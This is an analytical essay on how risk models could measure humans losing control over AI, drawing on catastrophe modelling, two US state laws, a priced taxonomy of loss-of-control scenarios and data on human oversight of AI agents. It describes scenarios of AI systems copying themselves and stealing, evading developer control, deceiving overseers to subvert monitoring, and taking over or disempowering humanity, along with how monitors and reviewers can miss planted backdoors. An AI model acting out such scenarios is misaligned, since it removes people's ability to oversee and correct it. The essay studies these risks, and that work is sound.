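# Measuring the loss of human control over AI as an output of risk models

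## What a risk model reports, and what losing control could mean

A risk model estimates how often losses of a given size will happen. Insurers use such models for hurricanes and earthquakes, engineers use them for nuclear reactors, and researchers are now trying to build them for artificial intelligence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two linked tasks. Modellers build scenarios that trace a source of danger step by step to a harm, and they estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. The quantity used to measure severity can be called the model's loss measure. It is usually deaths or dollars, but it could also be hours of outage.

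Governments and AI companies say they want to manage the risk of humans losing control over AI, but there is no settled way to measure the loss. If people died as a result, we could measure the loss in deaths. But people might also go on living, perhaps comfortably, while no longer deciding what happens to them. A model that counted only deaths and money would then show no loss. Natural catastrophe modelling has loss measures that work, so comparing it with AI risk modelling helps show what is missing.

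### How a catastrophe model turns events into losses

The worst natural disasters are too rare for insurers to price from past claims, so modellers estimate losses from possible events instead. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of a loss-simulation engine for insurers, describes the usual steps. Modellers first generate a set of possible events, often by simulating 10,000 years of storms under present conditions, and give each event a probability. For each storm they map its strength on the ground, for instance the highest three-second gust at every point of a grid. The insurer supplies the exposure, a list of insured buildings with their locations, construction and value. (For AI, exposure is the amount of activity in which something could go wrong, such as the number of decisions, runs of an AI agent, or years of operation.) A vulnerability curve converts gust speed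 into the fraction of a building's value destroyed. Modellers multiply that fraction by the building's value and add up the results for all the buildings to get the loss from one storm.

What comes out is a table with one row per event. A table with only two floods in it is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Event | Rate per year | Loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
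| Moderate flood | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Severe flood | 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average annual loss is the sum of the rates times the losses, as Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, define it, and here it comes to 0.7. Only the severe flood causes a loss above 50, so losses above 50 occur at a rate of 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years on average. Either flood causes a loss above 5, which makes the rate for that size 0.025, or once in 40 years. Doing this for every size of loss produces the exceedance curve: for each size, the yearly chance or rate of a loss at least that large. (Chance and rate are nearly the same number when events are rare. If the floods arrive independently, a rate of 0.005 a year means a 0.499% chance of at least one in a given year.)

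The curve carries more information than the average. A single flood with a rate of 0.07 and a loss of 10 would also average 0.7 a year, but it would never cause a loss above 50. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the whole curve and objects to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

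These models have two limits. Modellers can add up average losses from different perils, but they must recompute the exceedance curve from the pooled events, because disasters may strike together or apart. Oasis LMF also acknowledges that users can check a model against real losses only where losses are fairly common. For rarer losses, they rely on expert judgement about whether the model is fit for use. Even so, the estimates of rare losses come from a model whose more common losses somebody has compared with claims.

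### Frequency and belief, events and states

A frequency is the expected number of defined events per unit of time or exposure, estimated from counts or from a model checked against counts. If a power plant's turbine has tripped four times in twenty years, its estimated trip frequency is 0.2 a year. A subjective probability is a person's or panel's degree of belief that something will happen, and it need not be based on counts.

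Kaplan and Garrick distinguish probability from frequency. For them, giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow means being as confident that it will win as that a coupon drawn from a basket of 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000, will be 632 or lower. This number expresses a degree of confidence and doesn't depend on running the race many times. Where a frequency exists but its value is uncertain, they put a probability distribution over the possible frequencies and update it as counts come in. They also defend using probability where there are no counts, arguing that a decision-maker then has nothing else to go on.

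That defence is reasonable, and Touzet and colleagues rely on the same idea for AI, where historical data are scarce. They treat expert estimates as degrees of belief, open to revision. But the presentation can mislead, because an exceedance curve drawn from beliefs looks just like one drawn from flood records. A reader who sees "0.005 a year" cannot tell from the number whether it is based on beliefs or records.

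Events also differ from state variables. A flood is an event with a beginning and an end, so people can count floods. The height of a river is a state variable because it has a value at every moment. To get a frequency from the height, someone has to choose a level and count how often the water passes it.

Writers on AI have described loss of control both as an event and as a gradual change. *Signals in the Noise*, a 2026 paper on detecting it from public sources, traces a shift from early work, in which a capable system either stays under human control or does not, to later accounts in which control erodes through drift and dependency. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) formalize both. They represent human agency at a given time as a state variable between 0 and 1, and the permanent loss of agency as an event with a probability. They warn that the scale is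 uncalibrated and only ranks levels of agency, so 0.4 does not mean half as much agency as 0.8, and a low value does not establish that agency has been permanently lost.

### What a loss measure needs

Deaths and dollars work in the flood table because they meet five conditions that are easy to overlook while they hold.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for evaluating deployed AI systems, calculates expected loss only for harms measured on a ratio scale, which has a unit and a true zero, such as money, hours of outage or people affected. The method rules out coding ranked grades ("low", "high", "severe") as numbers and averaging them. The true zero matters because moving it changes the average. In the flood table, adding 5 to both losses raises the average annual loss from 0.7 to 0.825, even though the floods are the same. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, an analyst can make that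 shift without noticing.

Damage is measured against a baseline. A storm's damage to a house is the difference between the house's condition before and after the storm. For failures involving AI, Srivastava requires the analyst to state a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the failure.

The rule for adding up harm across cases is simple for deaths, since ten in one town and five in another make fifteen. Property damage needs slightly more care, because two floods in one week cannot destroy the same house twice. Loss of influence is much harder to add up. If two people each lose half their say in a decision, it is far from obvious that this equals one person losing all of theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how their agency variable should treat the distribution of influence among people.

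Somebody can observe the loss. Adjusters visit the houses, claims arrive, and modellers correct the curve.

A threshold turns a loss into an event that people can count. *Natural Catastrophe Risk Management and Modelling* (Mitchell-Wallace, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the criteria that the reinsurer Swiss Re applied in 2014. Swiss Re added a disaster to its catastrophe database if it met any one of several thresholds, including total economic losses of $97.6 million, 20 people dead or missing, and 2,000 people homeless. These figures are conventions, and another firm could choose others, but two people who apply the same ones to the same year will count the same number of catastrophes.

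### Control over a system and control over outcomes

The phrase "loss of control" covers two different things. The narrower one, system-level loss of control, occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. Definitions vary widely in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* notes that a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails technically counts under lenient definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no consensus, with some definitions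 based on control and others on oversight. Still, a breach by a particular system happens at a specific time and place, so in principle someone can count it.

Disempowerment is the wider idea that people, as individuals or as a society, lose the ability to shape outcomes that matter to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through enough disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The paper also observes that writers often assume, without explaining how, that losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world. Disempowerment can happen even if every AI system in an economy obeys its operator perfectly, because most people's influence over that economy could still shrink.

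Disempowerment itself comes in several forms. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- **Domination**: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, in the sense that they can get people to do what they otherwise would not. Legitimacy matters here. A basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their benefit, and does not dominate them.
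- **Incapacitation**: people lose the capacity to build a good life, including the power to get food and shelter or to form social ties.
- **Disenfranchisement**: humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

These kinds of loss can occur separately, so a measure designed for one may miss another. People who are well fed and have close friends but no say in the future are disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Domination can be power that someone exercises or a capacity that goes unused, and an unused capacity produces no event to count. If one human dictator decided everything, humanity as a species would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, since a human would still be deciding. Anyone who thinks the dictator's subjects have lost control needs a measure of how people share power.

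Bales is concerned with AI systems that seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route on which nothing is seized. Gradual disempowerment, in their account, is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought in them. Voting and consumer choice give people some of that influence. The rest comes from the fact that firms and governments cannot function without them, and this dependence would weaken even if no AI system sought power. (They argue that the end state would be effectively irreversible.)

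Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, while their share of economic influence falls. Labour's share of US output, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, would drift towards zero, and people might live off capital or government payments. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Measuring deaths and lost income would eventually reveal absolute disempowerment but would miss relative disempowerment altogether. A model that counted only money might even record relative disempowerment as a gain.

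Some of this can be measured in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, examines what it calls situational disempowerment, which depends partly on whether a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate. The researchers chose this form of disempowerment because it is tractable, and do not claim that it covers every form. No threshold has yet been identified for whole societies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need to find the points at which human influence becomes critically compromised, and adds that the decline might go undetected until people had already ceded authority.

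Choosing a baseline is difficult for every form of disempowerment, because human control was never complete. Kulveit and colleagues call today's societal systems only "fairly aligned" with what people want, and note that states have seized property and revoked rights even when humans ran everything. People can still lose part of a partial control, so the objection cited by Chin and colleagues, that humanity cannot lose a control it never had, goes too far. But it does rule out measuring the loss from 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that people effectively settled 70 of every 100 important decisions before AI and settle 60 now. The loss is 40 decisions compared with full control and 10 compared with the past. If other causes would have lowered the figure to 65 anyway, the loss due to AI is 5.

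Fixing the baseline at a past date has a cost of its own. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system and defines an index of disempowerment at time t as

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)],

where V(alone) is what the person could have attained at the outset with no adviser, and E[V(t)] is the expected value of what they attain from time t onwards, with both valued by the person's original goals. The paper concedes that this holds everyone to their starting ability forever, although unaided skill decays when people stop using it. Comparing the person with what they could now do alone would avoid that, but the measured loss would then shrink as their own abilities declined.

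## The view that lost control is a cause and the loss is deaths and money

On this view, losing control of an AI system is one way a disaster can start, and the loss is the deaths and damage that follow. A risk model would include lost control as a step in its scenarios and report the results in the same units as other risk models. Leaving control out of the loss measure avoids the problem with baselines.

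There is a good case for this view. Deaths and dollars meet all five conditions for a loss measure, and coroners and insurers already record them. People also routinely give up control without coming to harm. Airline passengers cannot steer the plane, yet aviation regulators count crashes, not the passengers' lack of control. Anyone who proposes to measure lost control has to explain why handing a task to an AI system is a loss when handing it to a pilot is not. Such a measure could also count one harm twice. If an AI system shuts down a power grid and people die, the deaths already appear in the model, and adding a separate loss for lost control makes sense only if control matters apart from its results.

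Common units also make it possible to compare AI risks with better-studied ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numbers let decision-makers make this comparison and enforce limits. They cite a US aviation rule that requires failures preventing continued safe flight to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will increase yearly cyber damage tenfold but the damage does not change, its builders have reason to review the model.

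### Deaths and damage in two state laws

California and New York already define AI catastrophes by deaths and damage. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates companies that train the largest AI models, which it calls frontier models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

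- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control is therefore one possible cause of the harm. A model that could evade its developer's control but could not foreseeably cause harm on this scale would pose no catastrophic risk under the law.

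Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury. Even if no one is injured, developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is defined by the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

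The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same thresholds and the same clauses on control, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Under the act, a fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a stock market crash alone could not meet the $1 billion threshold. The state's financial regulator will publish yearly reports under the act from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

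Legislators chose these thresholds by convention, as Swiss Re did for natural disasters. A State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the California bill puts the threshold at more than 100 people. For loss of control, the requirement of a single incident matters more than the exact threshold. Harm that builds up over many years and many systems does not meet the definition, however large the total. Both laws also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government.

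### Twelve scenarios priced in dollars

The laws set a minimum size for a catastrophe but do not grade catastrophes above that minimum. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to grade the full range. They reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate.

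They wanted to place each scenario by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. They use economic impact as a proxy for both, on the grounds that worse disasters cost more and so do longer ones, such as long blackouts and recessions. Each scenario has one dollar figure, which supplies its position on both axes. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal, and the persistence axis adds no information to the severity axis. (Whether the difficulty of recovery deserves a measure of its own is a separate matter.)

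The axes run from 0 to 100, and the score is

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points.

Stix and colleagues divide the scale into three grades. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, is fairly easy to contain and costs less than $1.4 billion (a score of 62). They took this threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment set the threshold for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes at $100 million. Bounded loss of control lies above $1.4 billion and covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control, at about $550 trillion, is maximally severe and permanent, and human extinction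 is the main example. Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | The scenario's own mention of "billions" | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Treatment costs if 1% more US adults had an anxiety disorder | Bounded |
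| AI systems running power grids impose blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of EU and US electricity demand unmet for three months | Bounded |
| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | Trade losses from a conflict over Taiwan | Bounded |
| A security system locks administrators out of infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes scaled up to the whole US | Bounded |
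| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | The cost of COVID-19 | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated production network | $16.7 trillion | The fall in world output from 1929 to 1932 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 25–35% of people die, at $50,000 a life | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Average of total world wealth and an estimate at $50,000 a life | Strict |

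No scenario is a Deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that writers use "loss of control" for events above a certain size, larger than anything AI has yet caused. That inference is weaker than it looks, because they had already removed every scenario without an outcome they could price. The prices are also rough. For the security system, they range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, depending on which hurricane is used as the model.

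The price put on a human life also matters. At $50,000 a life, an event would have to kill 28,000 people to cost $1.4 billion. An incident that killed 51 people would pass the threshold in California's law, but would come to about $2.6 million and rank as a Deviation. Stix and colleagues used that price only for mass death and need not apply it to smaller events. Still, any scale that converts deaths into dollars needs a price for a life. The two state laws don't need one because they set separate thresholds for people and property.

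The estimate for the email assistant also leaves out distrust. In the original story, people become easily offended and distrustful of one another, and it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern. The estimate assumes that 2.74 million more Americans have an anxiety disorder and multiplies that number by $2,305, the average yearly cost of treatment.

Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment from the taxonomy because of its "uncertain nature", and list how to quantify it without extinction as an open question. Even so, two of the four extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment. One of those works defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and argues that extinction is its most likely form. The taxonomy gives a figure for extinction but would have none for a humanity that survived without any say in its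 future.

Stix and colleagues also give no likelihoods for the scenarios. Their table has a column of losses, like the flood table, but no column of rates, so nobody can draw an exceedance curve from it.

### From a scenario to a chance of damage

Murray and colleagues offer a way to estimate both columns. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cyber offence this gave 560 possible combinations, which they cut down using history and plausibility.
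2. Break each scenario into numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each tries in a year, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on historical rates where they exist.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly its scores on standard tests.
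5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, and combine each set of values into a yearly damage figure.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose 20 groups each attack 5 times a year, and an attack has two stages that succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. On average, two of the 100 attacks succeed each year, and if each does $30 million in damage, the expected annual damage is $60 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the second probability to 0.2, an average of eight attacks succeed and the expected damage rises by $180 million to $240 million.

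The method is meant to produce a statement of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages". An exceedance curve includes chance variation in damage from year to year, but this simulation's random draws reflect only the experts' uncertainty about the numbers. Suppose every expert agreed that a $10 billion attack happens once a century on average. Expected damage would be $100 million a year, and the simulation would give no chance of a figure above $1 billion, even though damage would be $10 billion in about one year in a hundred. The worst losses of control would also be rare and very damaging. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare losses are very large, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

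Murray and colleagues say the method should apply to loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. So far they have tested the method in depth only on cyber offence. There, they gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, having secretly falsified three, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with many past attacks to judge by. Loss of control has no AI-free baseline, as they note, so a modeller would lack the historical rates that anchor the cyber estimates. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption, and gradual disempowerment is a risk of that kind.

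### A rich society that cannot change course

Suppose a country hands its budget, power grid, courts and defence to AI systems over twenty years. National income doubles, and nobody dies because of the change. Elections continue, but when voters elect a party that promises to run these services differently, it can't keep the promise because no one remembers any other way to run them.

The recorded loss is zero. No incident has hurt 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property, so the country has had no catastrophe under either law's definition. The yearly damage that Murray and colleagues' method is designed to estimate is also zero. Stix and colleagues' chart cannot show this case, because its scale is logarithmic and zero has no logarithm.

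Defenders of the damage view can reply that the harm will come later. When a town's floodgate jams, the town loses nothing until the river rises, but its expected loss goes up immediately. The country's lost control can be valued the same way. Suppose each year carries a 2% chance of a problem that calls for a change of course, and the problem costs $10 billion if people can change course and $200 billion if they can't. Lost control then adds 0.02 × $190 billion, or $3.8 billion, to each year's expected damage, even in years when nothing goes wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a related "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has or could acquire enough resources and permissions that a single trigger could lead to disaster. A model that counts only deaths and money can represent this state as a higher chance of damage.

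The reply is strong, and it is enough for sudden disasters. But it depends on looking far enough ahead, and Murray and colleagues' cyber estimates cover only the next 12 months. A yearly chance of 2% grows to about 64% over fifty years, but nobody can use this year's test scores to say much about AI that far ahead.

This view also depends on tracing the harm back to its cause. If the country's problem takes the form of a recession, statisticians will record only that the recession cost $200 billion. To attribute $190 billion of that to lost control, someone must estimate what people would have done had they still been able to act. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to identify when control was lost. If no one knows when that happened, it is also hard to decide which later losses to count.

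Some of the harm from losing control may not involve deaths or lost money. For example, voters may want shorter working hours or smaller cities, even at the cost of some income. If they don't get them, the national accounts would show a richer country than the one they would have chosen.

Finally, the AI systems might go on governing well for as long as the country lasts, in which case the expected later damage is also zero. A defender of the damage view can say that the citizens have then lost nothing. Others will think the citizens have lost something because, as Bales describes it, domination can consist of a power over people that is never used. Data on deaths or damage can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether control is worth having for its own sake.

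## The share of consequential decisions made without effective human oversight

If control is worth having for its own sake, a measure of its loss should account for who decides, whether or not anyone is harmed. The most direct way is to count decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes similar measures for software operations, namely the fraction of certain actions that AI tools initiate and how often people override them.

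Such a count overstates the loss if people check the AI's work and correct it. It understates the loss if a check exists only on paper. The unsupervised decision share tries to allow for both:

U = 1 − (Σ wᵢeᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

The sums run over all consequential decisions in some period. The weight wᵢ is how much decision i matters, and eᵢ is how effective human oversight of it is, from 0 to 1. An effectiveness of 0.3 means if the decision were wrong, there would be a 30% chance of a person noticing and changing it in time. If nobody reviews the decision, the effectiveness is 0.

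### A benefits agency

A hypothetical agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year about welfare benefits. An AI system settles 800,000 of them on its own. The agency's 100 caseworkers review the AI's proposals in the other 200,000, about nine each per working day. These include all 20,000 cases in which the AI proposes to withdraw a benefit.

Caseworkers review 200,000 of the 1,000,000 decisions, and no human takes part in the other 80%. If the caseworkers catch only 30% of the AI's wrong proposals, their reviews are equivalent to 60,000 perfect ones, and the share of decisions without effective oversight is 1 − 60,000/1,000,000, or 94%.

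So far, renewing a travel pass counts as much as stopping someone's rent money. Suppose instead that a withdrawal counts 50 times as much as any other decision. The total weight is then 980,000 + 50 × 20,000 = 1,980,000. Decisions that nobody reviews make up 800,000 of this, or 40%, and reviewed decisions make up the other 1,180,000. If review is 30% effective, 354,000 of the total weight is under effective oversight and the remaining 82% is not.

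| | All decisions count equally | A withdrawal counts 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Share that no human reviews | 80% | 40% |
| Unsupervised share, if reviewers catch 30% of errors | 94% | 82% |

All four numbers describe the same agency in the same year. A minister who said that 40% of its decision-making lacks a human and a critic who said that 94% lacks effective oversight would both be right.

Giving withdrawals 5,000 times as much weight would bring the share that no human reviews below 1%, but the unsupervised share would stay above 70%, because even the reviewed decisions get only 30% oversight. Better reviewing could lower it further. If the caseworkers caught 60% of errors, the unsupervised share would fall from 82% to 64%.

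### Three choices behind the number

The share depends on what counts as one decision. Settling a claim involves confirming who the claimant is, checking their income, setting an amount and choosing a payment date. Software logs each of these steps, while a caseworker may log only the outcome. An analyst relying on the logs could easily count four decisions for each case the AI settles and one for each case a caseworker reviews. This would raise the share that no human reviews from 80% to 94% without any change in how the agency handles claims.

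One remedy is to give each case a fixed weight and divide it among the steps, so that splitting a case into more steps doesn't change the total. Another quantity that Kulveit and colleagues want to track, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, avoids the problem automatically, since ten purchases of $100,000 add up to the same total as one of $1 million. But money is a poor guide to how much many decisions matter. By dollar value, for example, stopping someone's $200 weekly payment would count for less than ordering office furniture.

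The share depends on which decisions count as consequential and how much weight each one gets. If only withdrawals count, a human reviews every consequential decision in the agency, and the unsupervised share is 70%. The weight of 50 is just as open to dispute. An analyst could base weights on the number of people affected, the money at stake or how long the effects last, and each would give a different figure.

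**The effectiveness of oversight** is the hardest of the three to observe, because the errors that matter are the ones nobody noticed. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a person formally in the loop may lack the time, information, incentives or engagement to contest the system's output. The direct test is to plant errors and see whether people catch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI companies' own research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Similar tests exist in other fields. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and US clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know.

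Tests that use planted errors probably make oversight look better than it is, because people are more careful when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests the same kind of test, and a reader replied that it would mostly catch the failures testers expect. Such a test could miss an office where staff notice the problem but don't act because they fear liability.

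A check must also come in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Whether this oversight was effective depends on how much damage the agent could have done before the run stopped.

The formula scores decisions one at a time, which can make sampling look worse than it is. Suppose caseworkers read one in every 100 of the AI's decisions and catch 30% of the errors they read. Any single error then has a 0.3% chance of being caught. But if a faulty rule keeps producing the same error, the caseworkers have a 95% chance of catching it within the first 1,000 affected cases, and the agency can then correct the rule for everyone. Because the same review provides good oversight of repeated errors but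 almost none of isolated ones, an analyst has to say which kind the score refers to.

The measure also depends on how the analyst scores decisions that people make themselves. If every human decision counts as fully supervised, an agency with no AI has an unsupervised share of zero, even if some of its decisions are careless and made by officials whom nobody can challenge. If human decisions face the same test as the AI's, an agency with no AI whose supervisors check one file in 20 would have an unsupervised share of at least 95%. Under this second convention, much of what looks like lost control would turn out to have been missing before AI arrived. Either convention is defensible, but comparisons over time make sense only if the analyst uses the same one throughout.

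### Measurements of AI agents at work

Anthropic has measured parts of this in its own logs. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its Claude AI models. A tool call is a single action by an AI agent, such as running code or sending a message. Claude then read each call in context and judged whether a human was involved.

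A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that the figure is lower for complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because these tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

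The unsupervised share would be 27% only if every call mattered equally and every human in the loop caught every error. If the humans caught 30% of errors, the share would be 78%.

The 73% figure is uncertain. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements, its findings that no human was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for instance when the only human text in a transcript was a message the AI was moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But they could also miss some involvement, because customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the calls were probably tests with nothing at stake. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and agents that work in many small steps were overrepresented in the sample. The data come from one company's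 customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

Claude also gave each call a risk score from 1 to 10. Anthropic treats these scores only as a way of comparing actions, so they are not on the ratio scale that Srivastava's method requires for weights.

The study also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, counting approvals understates oversight by experienced users. However, counting interruptions doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

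More recent figures show fewer human checks on individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that users approve 97% of requests when Claude Code does ask for permission. The approval rate alone is little evidence of how effective the checks are, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were bad. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

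In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these approvals, by default, with an automated check that blocks risky actions. Claude Code returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic reports that the automated check did at least as well as manual approval in every safety comparison it ran. The change may therefore reduce damage while raising the share of unsupervised decisions, since only human checks count as effective oversight. Loss of control would then appear to decrease if it were measured by deaths and dollars instead.

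The tool-call study counted actions, and many actions involve no real choice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gets closer to counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

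The overall share therefore depends on how finely someone divides the work. With ten planning and ten execution decisions in a session, people would make 45% of them. With ten planning and 90 execution decisions, they would make 25%, although they chose the project in both cases. The study measures who made each decision, not whether anyone could have corrected it. A programmer who lets Claude choose the code may still test the result. The study also leaves out sessions in which no person takes part. Anthropic says these account for a substantial share of activity, and they are probably where oversight is weakest.

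### When AI companies delegate their own research

The lowest figures for human review come from inside the AI companies, whose agents now do much of the work of building new AI. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that dedicated safety reviewers look at less than 0.01% of what these agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, roughly one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

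These numbers exclude the employees who set the agents to work and look at the results, but those employees are also short of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This may be a sensible use of their time, but it means they see the work through another layer of software.

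Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Leading means doing most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. The share of work done without effective oversight could therefore be lower than 26% if this supervision works well, or higher if it is weak, because Claude also does large parts of the work it doesn't lead.

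A company-wide average can hide the situation that most worries Pistillo and colleagues, in which AI leads every task in a line of research. If AI leads a quarter of all tasks across 20 lines of research, it might lead a quarter of the tasks in each, or every task in five and none in the others. The average would be the same, but in those five, AI systems could be improving AI systems from start to finish with little human direction. Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting each category of task separately and flagging any line of research in which AI leads everything. Similarly, the benefits agency's 94% could mean thin oversight everywhere or none at all for disabled claimants.

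### From companies to whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence over a whole society. For the economy, they suggest reporting AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, alongside the measures of corporate decisions and unsupervised spending. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. Their political indicators include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it.

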